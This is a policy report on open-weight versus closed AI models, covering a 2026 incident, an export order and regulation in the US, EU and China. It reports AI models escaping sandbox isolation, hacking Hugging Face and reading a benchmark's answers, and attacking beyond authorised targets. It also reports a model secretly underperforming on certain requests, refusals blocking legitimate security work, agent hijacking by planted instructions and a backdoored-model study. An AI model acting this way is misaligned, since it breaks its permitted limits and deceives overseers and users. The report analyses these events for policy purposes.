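In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards removed. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face and read the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

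Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's perspective. The intruder uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's servers run hidden commands. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not yet know whose models were responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that they were its own.

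Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring had detected the attack. The security team wanted a model to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but the log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped the team reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, this analysis did not send any of the credentials in the log outside the company.

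The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can block urgent and legitimate work, and that an open-weight model from June was good enough to do that work. It does not show how often this happens, or that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis than Claude would have been. Hugging Face also had advantages that most victims lack, including the expertise and hardware to run models. A vetted account might have avoided the problem. Anthropic had said in May that security professionals could apply to use its models without some of the safeguards, and Hugging Face does not mention applying.

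Despite its commercial interest in open models, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The attack came from OpenAI's closed models. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

### What closed providers changed

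OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists tighter network controls, stronger isolation of running models, more monitoring and a central incident-response team. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked something outside the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI both designed the test and trained the model.

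These changes make another escape less likely, but they don't help a victim when a closed model refuses to read its logs. The wider access that providers introduced later is more relevant to that problem. OpenAI added the Daybreak tiers in August. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers with less blocking for qualifying security professionals, and moved Glasswing members into one of them. Both companies had been working on such access before July, so the incident may not have caused these changes in access.

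Over the same period, OpenAI made its public models stricter. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Any unvetted defenders using those accounts may now have more trouble than Hugging Face did.

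### Why defenders may need to self-host

Closed models can refuse legitimate security work because many security tasks look like attacks. A tester often has to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and an investigator has to give the model an intruder's commands to understand an intrusion. A filter that uses only the text of a request cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers. Vetted access deals with these refusals, but only for defenders who get approval before they need it. An open-weight model may also refuse, but its user can fine-tune it to stop.

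Even with approval, defenders may be unwilling or unable to send sensitive data to another company's servers. A company that makes payment systems or military equipment may not want to share its unreleased code, particularly when it is asking the model to list every flaw in it. Some organisations keep their most sensitive networks disconnected from the internet, so staff cannot use an external API there. After a break-in, the logs may contain working passwords and customers' data, and the victim may have to show a court or regulator exactly who handled the evidence.

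Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. This is sensible for a bank or a large hospital group, but a small business would probably do better to arrange in advance for a security company to help.

Self-hosting also lets defenders outside the vetted programmes use models to look for flaws. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, maintainers whom Anthropic had not invited could for the first time use a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview. Attackers got it on the same day, although Z.ai had first limited access to selected security partners for two weeks.

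### What the next head start would have to cover

On 1 December AISI published a result that suggests the next window will be harder to use. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

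| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. Both Astra models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its simulated networks before.

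Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out important limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. The network had automated defences but no people watching it, and AISI did not test whether the models could avoid detection. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network once inside than that they can break in from the internet.

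The security company Irregular was more cautious in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results may differ because the testers used different targets, and a setup error probably made Zero Energy easier. AISI, however, thinks its result understates what the models can do.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in hacking if it can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI says its result supports that rating for both Astra models. Fixing software would still help against these models, but an attack on a network can also exploit how its owner set up machines and permissions. A software maker can send one patch to millions of customers but cannot fix each customer's network configuration, so Glasswing's approach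 of starting with a few hundred important organisations would cover less of the problem.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to a limited group on 3 September and planned to open it to paying users within days. Most defenders therefore got the public version at about the same time as everyone else, and safeguards had to stop attackers from using its full hacking ability. If an open-weight model takes as long to match Astra as GLM-5.3 took to approach Mythos Preview, that model will be public around 24 January 2027. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months gives a range from early January to early April, and both projections are rough.

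The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Organisations can reduce their exposure without access to any AI model.

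## What are the risks of depending on a few closed providers?

A closed provider can change a model, raise its price or switch it off, and a government can order the provider to do so. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models three days after their release. Open weights protect users from sudden withdrawal, but most people cannot run the largest open-weight models themselves, and the strongest are mostly Chinese.

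### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners.

Two days later, Amazon called officials to tell them its researchers had found a way past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models.

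An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. The formal order, which came at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US export control on a specific frontier model.

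Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also says that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom it showed Amazon's report, also thought the response went too far. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

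On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

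### How customers responded

More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could fall back on the slightly older Opus 4.8, but software that automatically used the newest model could still stop working.

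European companies mostly concluded that they needed several suppliers. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models (Marchandon, *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Orange wanted Europe to have a service that "will never be switched off on a whim". Orange runs telecoms networks and data centres, so it would gain if more European AI ran on them.

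Z.ai used the shutdown to promote open weights, and its shares rose by more than 30% in a day after it released GLM-5.2. But customers had already been moving to Chinese models before the order. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the previous week were all from Chinese companies. Price was a large part of the appeal, since a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% in the following quarter, so any business it lost over the shutdown was small compared with new demand.

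### Outages, prices and retired models

Ordinary outages are much more common than government orders. In early September 2026, ChatGPT had its second outage in three days (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*).

A company's backup AI service can be open-weight or closed, but it needs to run outside any cloud the main service uses. Suppose each service is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both will be down at once for only 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both will be down for over four hours a year. A small company could run the backup on its own server, but that server may well fail more often than a large provider's.

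Prices can rise when a provider replaces a model. In November 2024 Anthropic charged four times as much for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for the previous Haiku because the new model was more capable. Customers could keep using the cheaper model only as long as Anthropic offered it. When Fable 5 came back in July 2026, Anthropic included it in most subscriptions for only a week, after which subscribers would have to pay extra. Bills can also rise sharply with heavier use. Orange told Reuters that Uber had spent its 2026 token budget in four months.

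Providers can retire models just as abruptly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. As with Codex in 2023, OpenAI extended access after users complained, and it decided how long the extension would last.

### Changes and faults that users cannot see

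When Fable 5 launched, it could deliberately give a weaker answer, without telling the user, if it detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction in a 319-page safety document, where researchers found it within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a day after the launch the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

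Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03% of traffic. A customer who checked 1,000 random requests would have had only about a one in four chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.9997^1000 ≈ 0.26), and even then could not have told a deliberately weak answer from an ordinary mistake. The restriction became public only because Anthropic, to its credit, wrote about it. If a provider kept a similar restriction secret, outsiders might never learn of it.

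Providers can miss faults too. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Users complained for weeks, and Anthropic later admitted that its own tests had not detected the decline.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot secretly change a copy that someone else holds. A customer who suspects that a host is running the model badly can run the same weights elsewhere and compare the results. Neither safeguard helps with a fault that was in the weights from the start.

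### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can bypass its safeguards, just as if the developer had published the weights. The public then faces most of the misuse risk of an open release without the benefits, because only criminals or a foreign government have gained access to the weights.

The best-documented leaks of model weights came from people who had permission to use them. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Letting a bank or ministry run a closed model on its own computers reduces its dependence on the provider, but also creates another place from which the weights can leak.

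One defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the developer's network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about nine days at 10 megabits per second, giving the developer much longer to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They work because the weights are large and the answers sent to customers are small. They do not stop distillation, which needs only the answers.

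### How concentrated is the market?

Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language-model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. These three shares alone give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

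But the leader can change quickly. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% and Anthropic's at 12% in 2023. On OpenRouter, by contrast, Chinese open-weight models handle most of US companies' tokens, but Menlo's figures count spending and are probably closer to how large companies buy AI.

Critics worry about how the leading companies could use their position. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while planning to sabotage other people's. If better models help a company build even better ones, restricting other people's AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up those most willing to break its rules, and it did make the restriction visible, but it still decides which research to restrict.

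A provider can also compete with its own customers. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some founders lost trust in Anthropic after it launched Claude Design, which competes with the products of its partner Figma. Founders who moved to open-weight models often saved money too, so it is hard to say how many left because of distrust.

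Having only a few providers also gives a government more power over AI. One person familiar with the June order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", because other companies would avoid angering the White House. Yet a company that controls its model can refuse a government's requests, whereas the government could use an open-weight model without asking. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic did not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

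### Countries and activists that want independence

In response to the June order, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the restricted American models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. All three responses sought better access to closed American models, whereas South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

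Jensen Huang argued for open weights in London in October. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him as saying that some work is too important for a country to outsource to a system it cannot inspect. He thought closed models were fine for less critical work. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia would sell more chips if every country ran its own models, but the June order is an example of the risk he described.

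Activists who depend on a closed provider may expose their plans to their own government. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her requests, and a government can ask for them or a spy can steal them. She may also lack a bank card that the provider accepts. A model on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein has spent two years training activists to use AI, and says they have built tools such as apps for the families of political prisoners.

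His argument is strong for people whose requests could put them in prison. But he concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet good enough to run the assistants that activists need. If the dissident rents a larger open-weight model from a host, the host can read her requests just as OpenAI could.

### How much independence do open weights give?

Most people who want to use the best open-weight models buy access from a host, because the models are too large for their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. The weights alone need eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A laptop might run a model with 14 billion parameters, which is 200 times smaller.

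Customers who use an open-weight model through a host are still less dependent than customers of a closed model. If the host raises its price or shuts down, another can offer the same weights, so the customer does not have to validate a new model. But a government could order every host in its country to stop offering a model. In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

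Self-hosting also shifts some of the dependence to chips. Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, and the US government already restricts their export. Losing access to new chips has a less sudden effect than losing an API, because the chips already in a country's data centres keep working. But they wear out over several years, and newer models may need more of them than the country has.

Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The chip maker announced the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the site open, and other sites can host the same files. But when Huang briefly resigned this autumn, people in the industry feared that Nvidia would support open models less, which suggests how much open models rely on one company.

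Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters in June that "now there are only Chinese models in open source". That was an exaggeration, and Mistral and Amazon have since published large models, but in December the best US open-weight model was still well behind the best Chinese one. A country that downloads a Chinese model can keep it, but has no guarantee of getting the next one. If China stopped its companies from publishing weights, the downloaded model would still work but would fall further behind newer models over time.

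### Political bias and security in Chinese models

When CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in September 2025, it found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants companies to buy American AI, but the direction of the result is not surprising, since Chinese rules require public AI services to respect the state's political line.

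In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights itself and asked the model to write code. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the answers when the request had no political content, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this. Training the model to be hostile to certain subjects may have made it worse at unrelated work whenever those subjects came up. CrowdStrike sells security products, but it also signed the July letter supporting open weights, so it has no clear interest in discrediting them.

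In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were also easier to hijack: they were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. GLM-5.2 later did better, but the summary in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes no results on political bias. The findings from 2025 may not hold for the newest models.

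Self-hosting solves only some of these problems:

| Problem with a Chinese model | Through the developer's own service | On the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer receives the user's data | Yes | No, if the user blocks outside connections |
| The developer can change or withdraw it | Yes | No |
| It gives slanted political answers | Yes, and extra filters may remove more | Yes, unless the user retrains it |
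| It writes worse code on certain subjects | Possibly | Yes, in CrowdStrike's test of R1 |
| Planted instructions can hijack it | Yes | Yes |

Orange compares running a Chinese model in Europe to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The comparison works for data, because a self-hosted model need not send anything abroad. But it leaves out the risk that the model could write insecure software or give a student censored answers about Tiananmen Square.

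Users can change some of this behaviour. In February 2025 Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided, using about 40,000 prompts on roughly 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that the model reasoned as well as before. Because open-weight models are easy to retrain, criminals can remove safeguards and other users can remove censorship. Retraining works best on subjects that someone has thought to test, so it might have missed the effect that CrowdStrike found.

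A hidden instruction would be even harder to find. In 2024 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that any model, American or Chinese, could contain such a backdoor, but it is not evidence that a Chinese developer has built one. A bank or ministry can reduce the risk by limiting what the model can access and having people or other software check its code.

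### Are a few providers easier to oversee?

A regulator can question five companies, inspect their logs and fine them, but it cannot do the same with everyone who has downloaded a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall downloaded weights.

The June events partly support this argument. Amazon found a weakness and told the government, which knew which company to contact. Anthropic had a fix within three weeks, and it reached every Fable user at once, which would not have been possible with open weights. Public criticism also led Anthropic to drop its hidden restriction within a day.

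But closed providers are easy to oversee only if outsiders can see what they are doing. Users learned about the hidden restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it, and OpenAI had to tell Hugging Face whose models had attacked it. The same control that makes a provider accountable also lets an official cut off its customers on weak evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process. On 12 June the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of the flaw, and the order took effect immediately.

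## How are open-weight and closed models governed?

A government can apply rules to an AI model at six points: the chips, the training, the release, the developer's service, other companies' hosting and the people who use it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control how the model is used or withdraw the release. The United States, the EU and China have responded differently. The White House left open models out of the pre-release review it drew up in August 2026. The EU eases some duties for open models, except the most powerful ones. China has proposed export controls that would restrict open release less than many private transfers of the same technology.

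### Where rules can take hold

| Point of control | What a rule can require | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for exports or large purchases | Still affects who can train a successor or run many copies |
| Before training | Notice to a regulator, or filtering of dangerous data | Too late for this model, though the effects of filtering remain |
| Before release | Safety tests, audits or a delay | Gone, because nobody can undo the release |
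| The developer's service | Monitoring, identity checks and bans | Gone for anyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Other hosts | Checks on customers, or removal of the files | Still there, but only where hosts obey the law |
| Users | Rules for products and penalties for crimes | Still there, if the authorities can find the user |

The framework by Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI (Tse et al.) calls distribution platforms and companies further down the chain "the main remaining levers" after a model's release. Sites such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope distribute the files, and cloud companies run models for customers. A law could require either group to check its customers' identities. But the framework also cites evidence that people often upload modified versions of a model without the original restrictions on its use.

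Some rules, such as those requiring labels on AI-generated content, depend on a provider running the model as a service. The provider of a closed model can add a hidden watermark to every image the model produces. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the watermark out, and fine-tuning can remove one that the developer built into the weights.

For an open-weight model, then, the release is the last moment when a government can stop everyone from getting it.

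### The American review of closed models

The US government has tested some models by agreement since 2024, when it signed deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government renegotiated those deals and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

On 4 August the White House showed companies a broader framework for reviewing models before release. According to Forlini (2026), the White House does not plan to publish the framework, and participation is voluntary. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.

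A participating company would give the government 30 days to review a model. During the review, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The government's method for measuring models' hacking ability is classified, so outside researchers cannot check whether it works.

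The framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Fortune (2026) points out that this leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review would probably not have reached Alibaba or Moonshot anyway. The exclusion matters more in practice to American developers of open-weight models, such as Amazon and Nvidia.

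Officials also have few laws they can use to control published weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked because one company controlled access to the models.

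### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

State laws are the main binding rules for frontier developers in the United States, and they generally apply to both open and closed models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It sets the strictest requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

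New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The state has already opened registration, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect in 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

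An audit or safety framework can improve any model before release, but a developer can report only the misuse it sees. An open-weight developer may see so little that it could comply fully with the 72-hour incident-reporting rule and still report almost nothing.

Congress could override these laws. A bill to suspend conflicting state laws for three years has stalled in the House, according to Enterprise DNA. The company sells AI training to businesses, so it has an interest in making compliance sound complicated.

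### The EU's relief for open models and its limit

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training data summary.

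For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models with restrictive licences, such as those that ban commercial use or require some users to buy a separate licence. This could exclude some well-known open-weight models. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of revenue from companies that host their models.

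The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the developer can contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply.

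The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and according to Enterprise DNA, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, which would stop a closed service but leave existing copies of an open-weight model working.

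### China's move towards tiers

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered open-weight and closed models, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. Officials also raised the possibility of limiting funding for AI start-ups and treating the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tightening controls.

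Chinese legal scholars had been developing a more detailed approach. At a meeting that a division of the Supreme People's Court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Open release after filing with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology for national security | No open release in principle, or only within strict limits |

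Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone find software flaws or make components of biological weapons. That list would presumably have barred the publication of GLM-5.3. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public. Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, noted in August that the idea had not yet become law.

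The government made its first formal proposal on 16 October, when it published draft additions to its catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), companies may not export technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list and need permission to export those on its restricted list. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI.

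Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of technology for AI that generates and mutates malicious code. It would only restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A model trained for hacking could fall into either category, because the same skills help it find a flaw and write an attack.

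The commerce ministry explained the draft's treatment of different kinds of access in answers to reporters, which 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| An API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A small version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Open release | Automatic licence, with approval more or less on filing |
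| The company's own cloud abroad | May get an automatic licence |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Export licence |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

The American review and the Chinese draft therefore focus on almost opposite things. The US government wants to see closed models that people will use through a service, while the Chinese government does not cover such services and wants to know when the technology itself leaves the country.

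The new lists were still a draft when the consultation closed on 15 November, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. They must do so until the final version takes effect. According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Through registration, the government learns early about releases that it could later restrict.

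Webster thinks Beijing has not decided whether to restrict open-weight models. He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a ban, since the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach a large audience. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen seems more likely to lead officials to restrict them. Officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give China some months to react. This is a reasonable guess, but the extra time would not help much if the danger came from something that only Chinese developers publish.

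### One model under three systems

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model called Heron, which finds software flaws almost as well as the best closed models. Heron uses 100 billion parameters for each token and learns from 40 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the computing is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

That is more than twice the EU threshold but only about a quarter of California's. The developer earns $300 million a year and publishes Heron for free. In the table, the developer is American in the first column and Chinese in the last, because China's export rules apply only to technology leaving China.

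| Who | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | No federal review, and too little computing for California's law | Notify the Commission, test Heron, reduce serious risks and document the model | Register the release if Heron uses a listed technology |
| Developer, after release | Few duties specific to AI | Report serious incidents that it learns about | Few duties under the export rules |
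| A company that hosts Heron | Few duties specific to AI | Usually does not become the model's provider just by hosting it | Security assessment and content rules if it serves the Chinese public |
| A company that fine-tunes Heron | Rules for the product it builds | Duties as a provider if it changes Heron enough | The same content rules if it serves the Chinese public |

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a model as a new provider if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Heron, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 operations, far more than almost any hospital or bank would use. Removing the safeguards also takes far less, so the test would not cover the most dangerous modifications. A criminal who made one would be breaking other laws in all three places, but the authorities could enforce those laws only if they could find the criminal.

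If the developer kept Heron closed, the American government might ask for 30 days to review it. The EU duties would hardly change. Under the Chinese draft, the developer could sell foreigners access through an API without an export licence. The developer could also keep monitoring Heron in all three places.

Coverage is weakest in the United States, where a start-up could publish Heron without telling anyone. If a large company trained it with five times the computing power, California law would require the company to publish a safety framework, but there would still be no federal review.

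These thresholds are crude because a developer could distil a stronger model into a smaller one and reach similar ability with less computing. Measuring ability directly would be better, but it takes longer and testers can disagree, as they did over GLM-5.3.

### Release by risk tier

Tse and colleagues propose sorting open-weight models into three zones. Green models are safe enough for full release, even if someone modifies them maliciously. Yellow models call for restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers, or through an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. Developers would suspend the release of red models.

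To choose a zone, the developer considers what a capable attacker could do with the model, who might attack, where people would use it and how well society could cope. The framework recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because fewer safeguards remain after release. Z.ai notably endorsed this, even though a strict reading would have made it harder for the company to publish GLM-5.3.

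Under the framework, developers should also test the most dangerous version of their model that a well-resourced attacker could make, repeat the tests after important changes, and review the total risk from successive releases. These are good ways to address weaknesses in ordinary safety testing.

But the framework sets no numerical threshold for combining the four considerations, and the company that wants to publish a model decides which zone it belongs in. The framework also presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but the final stage was full publication, so in practice a yellow model can differ from a green one only in when it becomes fully public.

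A government could fix part of this by having an independent body assign the zone. That would make Chen's proposal stricter than the framework, but it would also let officials block a model for political reasons. The officials would need to publish their criteria and let developers appeal, which is difficult when the tests are secret.

### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

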